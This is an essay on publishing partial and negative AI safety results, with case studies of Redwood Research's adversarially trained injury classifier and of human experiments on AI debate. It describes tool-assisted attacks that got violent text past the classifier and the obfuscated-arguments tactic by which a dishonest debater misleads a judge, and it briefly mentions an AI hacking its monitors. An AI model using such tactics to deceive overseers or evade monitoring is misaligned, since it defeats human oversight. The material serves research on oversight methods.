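# Publishing partial and negative results in AI safety research

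## What partial and negative results are, and what their publication is worth

AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of this work is experimental. A team builds a method, tries it on a language model and measures what happens. Often the method is useful but doesn't do what the team wanted, and sometimes it does nothing. The team then has to decide whether to write up the work, how strongly to word the claim, and whether to publish a modest gain immediately or hold it back while looking for something better.

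A team's decision about whether to publish a negative result affects other teams in the field, because they draw on the same ideas. If one group tries an idea and drops it without publishing the result, another group may think the idea is new and may spend months on it.

### Four kinds of outcome

The main goal of a method is what its authors built it to achieve, and a proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. Suppose a team wants a monitor that catches a chatbot lying to its users. The main goal is to catch lies in real use, where nobody has marked which statements are lies. The team can instead measure how often the monitor picks out the false statements in a test set the team wrote itself, which is the proxy. The team also needs a baseline, the simple or standard method that a new one must beat to be worth using. Here the baseline might be a second chatbot that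 reads the conversation and flags anything that looks dishonest.

If the monitor catches the lies the team cares about, and more of them than the baseline does, the team has a positive result. If accuracy goes up on the test set but the monitor fails on lies from other settings, the result is partial, meaning the method improves one or more proxy metrics but does not reach its main goal. A result is negative if the method fails, in a sound test, to do what its authors claimed or hoped, which is evidence against the method. If the team trained the monitor on forty examples and later found a bug in the code, the attempt is inconclusive because poor execution could explain the failure.

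The line between partial and negative results is not sharp. A method can beat the baseline on one test and lose on the next, and whether that result is partial or negative depends on the authors' stated goal. Usage is also looser elsewhere. Social Science Space, a website about social research, notes that people also apply "negative result" to small refinements of earlier findings and to results that overturn an expectation.

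Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) give a stricter definition in *Position*, a paper that urges machine learning researchers to publish more of their failures. They start from the null hypothesis, the default assumption that a study tries to overturn, such as that a drug works no better than a placebo. In empirical machine learning, they write, the usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant subset of problems. A study's result is positive if it rejects this hypothesis and negative if it cannot. They count two kinds of negative result: a new method fails to beat the state of the art, or an established method does worse than expected. They think the field already treats papers of the second kind more kindly.

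For safety work, the first problem with this definition is its reliance on "predictive performance". A significant gain on the lie monitor's test set rejects the null hypothesis, so it counts as a positive result even if the monitor is useless once the chatbot has users. The definition also has no place for partial results. Karl and colleagues know that a model can score well without being useful. They cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of machine learning models for detecting or forecasting COVID-19, which identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising in detail and found no model of any clinical use. Presumably many of those models had outperformed a baseline on some metric.

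A small enough test will fail to reject almost any null hypothesis, so the definition counts both a careful experiment on thousands of examples and a botched one on forty as negative results. Karl and colleagues say later in their paper that a negative result deserves publication only if the experiment had a sound design and enough discriminating power. For safety research, that condition belongs in the definition itself. Some safety claims also concern the rare worst case, and a method can be significantly better than its predecessor on average but still fail far too often to rely on.

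### What stays unpublished

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up positive results, and of journals and conferences to accept them, more often than other results. If twenty teams separately test a useless method, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, on average one team will see a gain that isn't there. Readers who see all twenty results can recognize that gain as a fluke, but if only that team publishes, the method appears to work. Karl and colleagues link publication bias to such false positives and point out that machine learning is especially exposed because its gains have become so small. They cite a reassessment of contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, that found several winners' margins were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

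In medicine, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human subjects, requires researchers to make negative and inconclusive results public along with positive ones (Karger, *Being positive about negative data*). Machine learning has no comparable rule. It is hard to say whether AI safety researchers are any better at reporting such results than the rest of the field. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher says he thinks publication bias has taken hold among them too, but that is one researcher's impression.

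The best figures come from science as a whole. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) ran an online survey for the publisher Springer Nature over two months from November 2024, in five languages, and kept 11,069 complete responses from 166 countries. All respondents had published in a peer-reviewed journal and expected to do so again. The questions covered "null results", meaning outcomes that do not confirm the desired hypothesis, which includes inconclusive attempts as well as negative results.

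In a survey of researchers, 98% saw some benefit in sharing null results and 85% called it important. The survey also found that 53% had run a project that yielded mostly or only null results. Of those researchers, 68% had shared the results in some form, often informally, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

The chapter *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* looks at why 1,489 people with null results had never tried to share them, despite thinking it important to do so. Of these, 69% expected journals to reject the work, 52% did not know which journal to send it to, and 37% had not known that any journal would accept null results. Lack of time deterred 20%, and worry about careers deterred only 13%.

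The fear of rejection may be exaggerated, since 58% of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a manuscript based on null results said that a journal had accepted their most recent one. However, that figure does not account for earlier rejections. One American physicist described three rejections before a fourth journal accepted the paper, and added that colleagues who do not read that journal still call the disproved idea plausible but untested. Authors also choose which null results to submit, presumably their better ones, and the survey has no comparable figure for positive results.

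None of these percentages applies directly to AI safety. Emery and colleagues recruited through Springer Nature's own mailing lists, websites and social media, so people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer. Researchers in medicine and biology made up 46% of the sample, while those at companies, which do a large part of AI safety research, made up 4%. But the gap between approving of sharing null results and actually sharing them is so wide that it probably exists among safety researchers too.

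### What a known dead end saves

The main argument for publishing failures is that other people can then avoid repeating them, and some evidence shows that they do. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that 27% of all respondents had at some point changed a planned study to avoid duplicating one that had found nothing, and 13% had cancelled a study. One materials scientist had shown that only false positives were sustaining a line of research on removing sulphur from coal. Many people read the paper, but few cited it, because work on the topic more or less ended after it came out. Citation counts can therefore understate the value of a negative result.

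Economists have modelled how much a field loses when failures stay hidden. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2016) imagine two firms in a race, each able to work on one of two research lines at a time. The risky line pays a large sum if it is good and nothing if it is a dead end, and both firms start with the same estimate of the chance that it is good. The safe line pays a smaller but certain sum to whichever firm finishes first. At the start, the risky line is the better bet. Findings arrive at random, faster on average for one firm than for the other. Successes are public because the winner patents them, but neither firm can see the other's failures or which line the other is working on.

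A firm that hits the dead end moves to the safe line of research without telling its rival, because the rival would then switch too and compete for the safe prize. The rival therefore keeps working on a line that the first firm already knows is worthless. Akcigit and Liu call this loss the dead-end inefficiency.

Their other loss is less obvious. A firm still on the risky line knows that it would have heard about a success. Each quiet month makes it a little more likely that the rival has found a dead end and said nothing. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in the working-paper version of the article, derive how fast the doubt grows. If the rival makes findings at a rate of λ per month, then a firm that has found nothing itself and heard nothing for *t* months should put the chance that the line is good at

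μₜ = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt).

They set the model's parameters using rough figures from the pharmaceutical industry, where μ₀ is about 17% and the faster firm's λ is 6.5% a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has dropped to about 6% and it gives up, even if the line is good and the faster firm has not found anything yet. This early-switching inefficiency would vanish if firms announced their dead ends, because silence would then mean only that nobody had an answer.

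In the simulated drug industry, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug when they don't share what they know, and 11 years when they do. Sharing also lowers the cost per drug from $499 million to $382 million. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from data on an actual industry. The more general finding is that a very small incentive can make firms hide their failures. When Akcigit and Liu cut the net value of the prize for safe research to one dollar, the firms still concealed their dead ends, and the loss was still 12% of what full sharing would have achieved. Without that prize, the firms would gain nothing by concealment. The remedy in the model is to pay firms through a mediator for disclosing failures, and in the one-dollar case payments of 50 and 20 cents are enough. Akcigit and Liu do not offer this as a practical scheme, since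 the right payments depend on details that no real mediator would know.

The motive in the model only partly applies to AI safety. Companies that compete on AI products may well withhold results for the same reason as the firms in the model. Academic researchers more often lack the time or a place to publish, and some people withhold work because they consider it an information hazard, a true finding whose publication could help someone cause harm. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis by Bobtcheff and colleagues showing that competing researchers can themselves be better off if everyone publishes negative results, when the race is not winner-takes-all.

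Withholding a result, however, affects outsiders the same way whatever the reason. A safety researcher who has a seemingly obvious idea and finds nothing published about it has to guess whether nobody has tried it or several people have tried it and failed. One who guesses wrong either spends months on a dead end that others already know about or leaves a good idea untested because it seemed too obvious for nobody to have tried.

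### How much one failure shows

Akcigit and Liu make the simplifying assumption that a firm that reaches a dead end knows for certain that it is one. This matters a great deal outside their model, because research teams almost never have that certainty. When a method fails, the cause may be the idea or the way the team carried it out.

Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being workable. A competent attempt succeeds 60% of the time if the idea is workable and always fails if it is not. If a hundred such ideas each get one competent attempt, 30 are workable, and of these 18 succeed and 12 fail. The other 70 all fail. Workable ideas therefore account for 12 of the 82 failures, so one competent failure lowers the chance that an idea is workable from 30% to about 15%.

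A weak attempt, by a team with little time or the wrong tools, might succeed only 20% of the time on a workable idea. Then 6 of the 30 workable ideas succeed and 24 fail. Adding the 70 unworkable ideas makes 94 failures in all. The chance that an idea is workable after a failed attempt is therefore 24 in 94, or about 26%, compared with 30% before, so the reader learns almost nothing from the failure.

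| What the reader knows | Chance that the idea is workable |
|---|---|
| No attempt yet | 30% |
| One weak attempt failed | 26% |
| One attempt failed, equally likely to be weak or competent | 20% |
| One competent attempt failed | 15% |
| Four independent weak attempts failed | 15% |
| Two independent competent attempts failed | 6% |

The value of a negative result depends on the quality of the attempt behind it. A reader learns as much from one competent attempt that failed as from four weak ones. If the next team would pursue any idea with a better than one-in-five chance of working, only the competent failure would change its plans, not a single weak one.

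Readers also need to be able to judge how well the method was tested. If a write-up leaves unclear whether the attempt was weak or competent, readers can lower their estimate only to 20%, and they miss much of the value of a careful team's work. This is a strong reason for two of the things that Karl and colleagues ask of negative papers: usable public code, so that others can rule out a faulty implementation, and an analysis of why the method failed. Researchers can also run the same set-up on a problem where the method already works, which is a simple way to check whether the set-up is at fault.

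Nobody knows the 60% and the 20% in a real case, and the rows for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent. If two teams share code or a mistaken assumption about how to train the system, their failures count as closer to one independent failure than to two.

Readers of a partial result have to judge both how well the team did the work and how closely the proxy metric tracks the main goal. A large gain on a proxy that tracks the goal loosely can be worth less than a small gain on one that tracks it closely. When to release a partial result, if a stronger one may be on the way, is a separate problem with its own models.

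### Objections

Writing up a failure takes time that the team could spend on its next idea. Scher worries that it may not be worth that time for the individual researcher, or even for the community, particularly if the write-up appears somewhere the relevant people do not respect. In the Springer Nature survey, 26% agreed that the effort of writing an article on null results outweighs the benefits.

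Whether they are right depends on the length of the write-up and on the attempt. Suppose a short report takes two weeks to write and repeating the project would take another team three months. The report then saves time on average if it has better than about a one-in-six chance of sparing one team the repeat. A report on a competent attempt at an idea that many people are likely to have seems to meet that threshold easily. A report on a weak attempt, which moves the estimate from 30% to 26%, probably does not, and a paragraph in some other document is enough. However, the author spends the two weeks and another team saves the three months. Publication can therefore be well worth it for the field and still be a poor use of a particular researcher's time, which is why Akcigit and Liu want to pay for failures, and why some researchers have set up venues with lower demands.

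Readers also have limited time. Karl and colleagues cite a count of about 4,000 papers on artificial intelligence a month in 2023. Failures are surely more common than successes, and nobody could keep up if researchers wrote up all of them. Karl and colleagues concede that the average paper with an improvement will have more impact than the average paper without one. They do not want negative results to make up the majority of publications, and they see little sense in publishing a failure that everyone could have predicted. They leave it to reviewers to choose among the other failures by how surprising each one is and how deeply the authors have analysed it.

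Publishing failures in a searchable archive would require less work from reviewers. Nobody has to read about a failure when it comes out, because researchers need the report only when they are considering trying the same thing. But the archive has to be one that people in the field actually search, as the physicist's complaint about the fourth-choice journal shows.

The most serious worry about publishing a failure is that it may kill a good idea. The researchers may have chosen poor settings, tested on the wrong kind of problem or made a mistake in the code, and readers may remember only that the idea "doesn't work". Karl and colleagues rightly answer that positive results have the same weakness, since a lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets can produce a spurious gain. But even a competent failure is weaker evidence than a genuine success. In the example above, a success raises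 the chance that the idea is workable from 30% to 100%, while a failure lowers it only to 15%, because a version the team did not try might still work. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore claim less, and say which version of the idea failed and under what conditions.

Fifteen per cent is also well above zero, and many research projects start with worse odds. A reader who drops the idea for good after one failure has misread the evidence. Keeping the failure secret would not protect the idea either, if Akcigit and Liu are right that silence leads people to give up on good lines of work. Scher thinks that researchers who know what others are working on may all crowd into the same bets, or may avoid all trying the same bad idea first.

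Explaining why an idea failed can sometimes help others make it work. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues examined why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had trouble learning connections between distant steps. They found that the training signal shrank towards zero as it passed back through the sequence. Karl and colleagues give this as their example of a fruitful negative result, because three years later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a design, the long short-term memory network, that addressed that weakness. The 1994 paper would have been much less useful to them if it had reported only that recurrent networks did badly on long sequences.

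## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2022

Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory founded in 2021. One of its first projects aimed to build a language model system that would never write about anyone getting hurt, but the system fell well short of that goal. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this publicly in September 2022, four months after a first report that had made the project sound like a success. They also argued that the failure was not a negative result, because they had made too many mistakes for it to be evidence against their method.

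### The task and the method

The system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to add one more in which no character was injured. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained the reasoning to Filan in the August 2022 podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A powerful AI system might be able to do irreversible damage in a handful of actions. Its developers could perhaps check its behaviour carefully during training, but the same checks would cost too much once the system was in wide use, and by then it would have to act safely every time. The researchers wanted to practise on a harmless task with the same structure, in which one kind of output must never appear and only a person can tell for certain whether it has.

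*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of two models. The generator, a language model tuned on fan fiction, proposed sentences. The classifier, a model about a ninth of the generator's size, read each sentence together with the three before it and scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

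The researchers mainly wanted to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never let a description of an injury through, whatever the prompt. They believed it would have been the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

Redwood used adversarial training. In this method, people search for inputs on which the model fails, and the researchers add those inputs to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the model. Then the search starts again. If the method works, failures become harder to find with each round until nobody can find any.

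The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets, most of which contractors had labelled by hand. Contractors then tried to fool it by writing a prompt and a completion that clearly involved an injury, editing the text while watching the classifier's score, and submitting it once the score dropped below 5%. This produced 1,492 new training examples. Because writing them was slow, the researchers next had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful ones, kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and asked people to label them, which added another 12,514 examples.

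For the last round, Redwood built a tool to help contractors edit violent snippets so that the classifier scored them lower. The tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and contractors could click on any word to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In one recorded session, a passage about searching a building full of bodies started with a score of 67%. After 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, the score was 0.2%, though the passage still described bodies, now "mummified" and "rotting". Contractors used the tool to produce 4,904 training examples.

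### What the tests showed

To see what the adversarial examples contributed, Ziegler and colleagues trained each classifier on the same number of snippets, removing one ordinary example for every adversarial one they added. They then compared the baseline with the final classifier.

| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
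| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated share of the system's output with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Text quality (50% means no loss from filtering) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The first two rows show the clear gain. Contractors needed about twice as long to break the final classifier, and the increase without the tool was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5 times. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had written against earlier versions, while most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones. Retraining therefore seems to have removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

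The researchers could set the threshold at about 0.2%, so that the system rejected any sentence with even a slight chance of an injury, and raters hardly noticed a difference in quality between filtered and unfiltered text. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and filtering cut that rate roughly 800-fold. But the baseline classifier did this without any adversarial training. The reduction, the project's most impressive number, came from using a strict threshold on a task where a story can continue in many equally good ways, so discarding sentences does little harm to quality. Ziegler told Filan that he would not expect such a strict threshold to preserve quality so easily on tasks with less freedom.

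Adversarial training made no measurable difference on random text, but the test could not have detected a modest one. If the true failure rate had halved, the expected number of misses would have dropped from two to one, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there are more misses to count, and saw no meaningful difference, so a large improvement on random text is unlikely. The final classifier's two misses were both borderline: a remark that someone "didn't look so good" the last time they met, and a mention of a past life.

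The final classifier still had the worst kind of failure, although its failures had at first seemed milder. One researcher rated ten examples that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those that fooled the final one seemed somewhat less severe. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, then attacked the final classifier with the tool and in about 40 minutes produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler and colleagues describe a near-identical example, with an exploding heart, that took a researcher about an hour. The milder examples therefore reflected the contractors' habits at least as much as the classifier's strength.

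In another follow-up check, the researchers tested how much the classifier had learned from the adversarial examples. They gave it tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, about two thirds of which people had labelled as injurious. With the threshold at 50%, so that it flagged only text it rated more likely than not to contain an injury, it classified more than 99% of the rewrites as harmless.

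At its working threshold of about 0.2%, the same classifier had caught nearly all the injuries in these rewrites, so most of their scores must have been above 0.2% but below 50%. Training had slightly raised the classifier's scores for such texts without leading it to rate an injury as likely. This fits the researchers' own suspicion that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the telltale style of the contractors' rewrites. A classifier that gives odd phrasing higher scores will slow down contractors who write that way, but may be no better at spotting an injury described differently. If so, the time to find a failure was a poor proxy for the main goal.

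### From the first post to the correction

Redwood released the paper in May 2022 with a blog post explaining it to other safety researchers. According to the post, the classifiers had become significantly harder to break, and the work was progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI system behaving well in training while pursuing other aims. Redwood also wrote that finding one failure of the baseline classifier would cost around $10,000 by labelling random text, but about $8 with a contractor using the attack tool.

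Readers noticed the problems quickly. One asked whether the project had worked, since finding a failure took only twice as much effort as before and he had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude. Ziegler agreed that he had hoped for more, but thought the classifier was quite robust by the field's standards. Another reader pointed out that the thousandfold saving came from comparing a deliberate search with random sampling, which a contractor without the tool would also beat easily.

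Ziegler guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. When the researchers later measured it, contractors with the tool were 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as those without it. The researchers still suspected that the tool helped more with severe failures, which are tedious to construct by hand, but they had not measured this.

In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September the researchers published a second post. They wrote that they had fallen well short of their target, that the tone of the first post had been too positive, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They also linked to the new post in a notice at the top of the first one, so that readers following old links would see the correction first.

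The researchers corrected the impression that their results amounted to a success, but they did not retract any measurement. The first post had already reported the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes and the finding that adversarial training had not helped on ordinary text. Readers could have seen in May that these results fell short of the project's aim, and at least one did, but most people do not read a research announcement that closely.

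The paper's abstract also changed. The first version said that adversarial training had "significantly" increased robustness, and gave the drop from 2.4% to 0.003% that filtering with the baseline classifier had achieved. The revised version leaves out both and gives the times in minutes instead. This is an improvement, since readers can judge for themselves whether 26 minutes is a long time. But the abstract does not mention the original aim of a system with no failures that the team could find, so someone who reads only the abstract will learn that robustness doubled without learning that the project missed its target.

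### Why the authors did not call it a negative result

In the September post, the researchers wrote that they did not think they had demonstrated a negative result either, because poor training choices could explain what they saw.

The classifier was small and had only about 6,000 human-written adversarial examples to learn from, and the check at the 50% threshold suggested that it had not learned them. The researchers had also told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the injury, which rewarded ambiguous cases. Contractors therefore wrote texts that hinted at a past wound, and the classifier hardly ever trained on injuries as explicit as an exploding heart. The researchers updated the model only once while contractors were using the tool to collect training data, so the classifier had little chance to learn a trick that worked, and contractors could repeat it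 instead of finding another.

The most serious problem was the choice of task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would miss fewer for reasons unrelated to safety. The catastrophes that worry Redwood, such as an AI system hacking the computers that monitor it, take skill and wouldn't happen by accident. The researchers concluded that they should have chosen a task on which only a capable model could fail. Ziegler also told Filan that they should have trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it against a narrower one, to give it a margin of safety. A mix-up with a contractor made this worse by removing the "Unsure" option from the test labels, so many borderline texts counted as injuries.

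The Redwood researchers had reason to blame the execution rather than the method, because they still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to the problem. Most of their explanations are also untested, and they labelled their account of what robustness would take as informed speculation. They did, however, measure that the classifier had not learned its adversarial examples. Adversarial training cannot work if the model doesn't learn from the failures that people find, so this test provides little evidence about what would happen if it did. The result would have been much stronger evidence against the method if the classifier had learned the examples thoroughly and contractors could still break it just as easily.

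The result for the classifier was clearly negative. The team wanted a system without findable failures, and a single failure, the exploding character, is enough to show that they did not have one. The project was closer to an inconclusive test of adversarial training as a way to reach very high reliability, and the test was weak enough that it should barely change anyone's estimate of the method. The doubled search times are a partial result.

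The researchers drew roughly the right conclusion from the project. They took it as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a hard setting "while making lots of mistakes", but as little evidence about how a better attempt on an easier problem would go.

One reader asked why Redwood was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. The researchers answered that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that they could learn faster on simple tasks where a program can check for failures automatically. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised on that follow-up work, later wrote that the researchers made less progress than they wanted and gave up after several months. This is some further evidence against the approach, though Redwood ran both attempts and may have repeated some of its mistakes.

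### How readers responded

The safety researchers who commented on the correction welcomed it. One wrote that it made him hopeful about a field in which people who overstate something can admit it, learn and move on. He added that he had not seen Redwood make a similar error since. Another praised Redwood's researchers for not always trying to frame their work positively. A third tested the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3 and found that the model identified the injury if asked to go through the text sentence by sentence. Redwood's researchers replied that this was unsurprising, because they had built the passage to fool their own classifier. They said the useful question was how easily someone could build a new passage to fool GPT-3.

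The harshest criticism came in March 2023 from an anonymous group that reviewed Redwood as an organisation. Redwood had by then received about $14 million for its own operations, and the critics thought it had produced too little for the money. They called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against attack, and the best classifiers still got fewer than half of the images in a standard benchmark right after changes that a person would barely notice. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could write whatever they liked. The critics argued that reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

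Critics quoted the September post as evidence that the project had failed. Redwood's candour had made their work easier, and any organisation considering a similar correction will weigh that risk.

Steinhardt replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. People had told him that several of his most successful projects would not work, and if those projects had failed, the same people could have called the outcome predictable. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but handled it badly, and that the team should have noticed much sooner that its particular techniques would not succeed. In the simpler follow-up work, he thought it should have noticed this after one or two months. He attributed part of the delay to the team's unfamiliarity with the literature, including a few weeks it spent stuck on a problem equivalent to a known one.

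The critics then clarified that they objected only to starting on the problem without a new approach, not to the choice of problem. Both sides thought that more reading would have helped, and their remaining disagreement was mainly over whether it would have led the researchers to a better method or discouraged them from trying at all.

If the critics are right that specialists could have predicted the outcome, those specialists learned very little from the failure itself. The details were more useful. Ziegler and colleagues released their adversarial examples and trained classifiers, and the September post described which choices they would make differently. Another team could check the explanation of why the classifier failed to learn, or start from the same data with a larger model, without first paying contractors to write thousands of violent sentences.

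## Human experiments on AI safety via debate, 2020 to 2025

Redwood's researchers attributed most of their failure to their own choices. Almost two years earlier, researchers testing debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, had found a problem that better execution might not have solved. They published it without a solution, and other researchers have worked on it since.

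### How debate works

People can train an AI system by rating its answers, but only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions whose answers are too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things. The developers train both copies to win, and can then use the system's answers without holding a debate each time.

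"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily decide whether two weeks is soon enough without weighing every possible argument about Alaska and Bali.

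The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues supported this idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can still get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper's only experiment used an image classifier as the judge, and the researchers left the question of whether debate works with people to later experiments.

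### The problem that Barnes and Christiano left open

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They wanted attentive judges who would still find the problems hard, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Debaters defending a wrong answer found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so the researchers required them to state explicit claims and then continue the debate on one contested claim. Others made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, with no information about the later debate. People can't be copied, so in the human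 experiments a teammate who had read only that far could answer instead.

The researchers also changed the scoring. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever turns out to be closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore replaced wins with a score that is highest, on average, for debaters who state their true probabilities.

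Researchers found no remedy for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a few false steps, so that both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with an example from cryptography, slightly adapted here. The debate is about a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, because it has no factor in any of ten ranges that together cover every possible value of the smaller factor. One of these ten claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which. Whichever range the honest debater contests, the dishonest one splits it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about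 each. After three rounds, the debate has narrowed to one of a thousand ranges, which has a 0.1% chance of containing the smaller factor. A judge who checks that range will almost always find that the dishonest debater was right about it.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge what is suspicious about it. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and easy to break. In two honest arguments they published, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side. Each debater could say that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no good way to tell who was right.

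The researchers had hoped that debate could verify any argument, however long, if a person could understand each step. They came to think that it could verify only arguments that were short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes, and that many important decisions lack such an argument.

Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added that human debaters could often construct such arguments in ordinary language, and they published a recipe for doing so. They gave examples but did not report how many debates were won and lost. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts and was told that nobody had done so systematically. The examples still show that the rules do not guarantee a win for the honest debater, but they provide little evidence about how often the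 problem would arise with AI debaters.

### Two studies with short stories

The next published tests came from Samuel Bowman's group at New York University. The group used sandwiching, in which researchers give non-experts a method of supervision and see whether it brings them up to the accuracy of experts. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes sandwiching as the dominant way of testing such methods. In Bowman's version, an expert was someone who had time to read the text. The texts were stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions. A story takes about 20 minutes to read, and people without a time limit answer about 90% of the questions correctly.

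Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations from the story. The researchers recruited 194 judges online and gave them 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, judges could look at the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

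The quotations helped judges a little, and adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that most hurried readers in earlier tests had chosen by mistake, and that most people who had read the whole story had picked as the most tempting wrong option. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions.

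The judges seem not to have made much use of the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with them and 54 seconds without, hardly enough extra time to read two paragraphs. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading. But the judges had chosen to finish early, and giving pilot judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to their accuracy.

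The baseline in this study was also unusually strong because it included the quotations the writers had chosen to support their arguments. Showing the judge parts of a long text is one of the things debaters are meant to do. If the quotations count as part of the debate, judges did a few points better with a debate than with the story alone. The study is therefore better evidence that the writers' reasoning added nothing to the quotations than that debate as a whole did not help.

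In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) told other safety researchers that he would normally have waited longer to write up such work, but that some of the authors had constraints that made an early paper worthwhile. He called the result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. He wrote that most readers should not change their view of debate at all, because the set-up was so restricted: the debaters never replied to each other, and the judges were in a hurry. Parrish and colleagues also wrote that their study was not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of debate, and suggested that rebuttals might be necessary.

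Christiano replied that it was a shame people don't normally publish early and negative results, and that this result seemed a good foundation for work on more sophisticated debates. Barnes also posted material from her own debates about a short story, copied from a Slack conversation. She had concluded that debate would not work reliably on such questions, mainly because people often cannot say why they think a text implies something. Her 2020 update had dealt with physics, so readers of Bowman's small paper also learned of an earlier failure on a similar task.

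Six months later the group published a second study, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Writers added a rebuttal to each of the existing arguments. The researchers started with 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. At first the payments made it worthwhile to answer if a judge was at least 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this to 75%. The results after the second round were:

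| Judges could see | Sure enough to answer at | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

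None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but the results show no sign of a gain large enough to justify using debate on this task.

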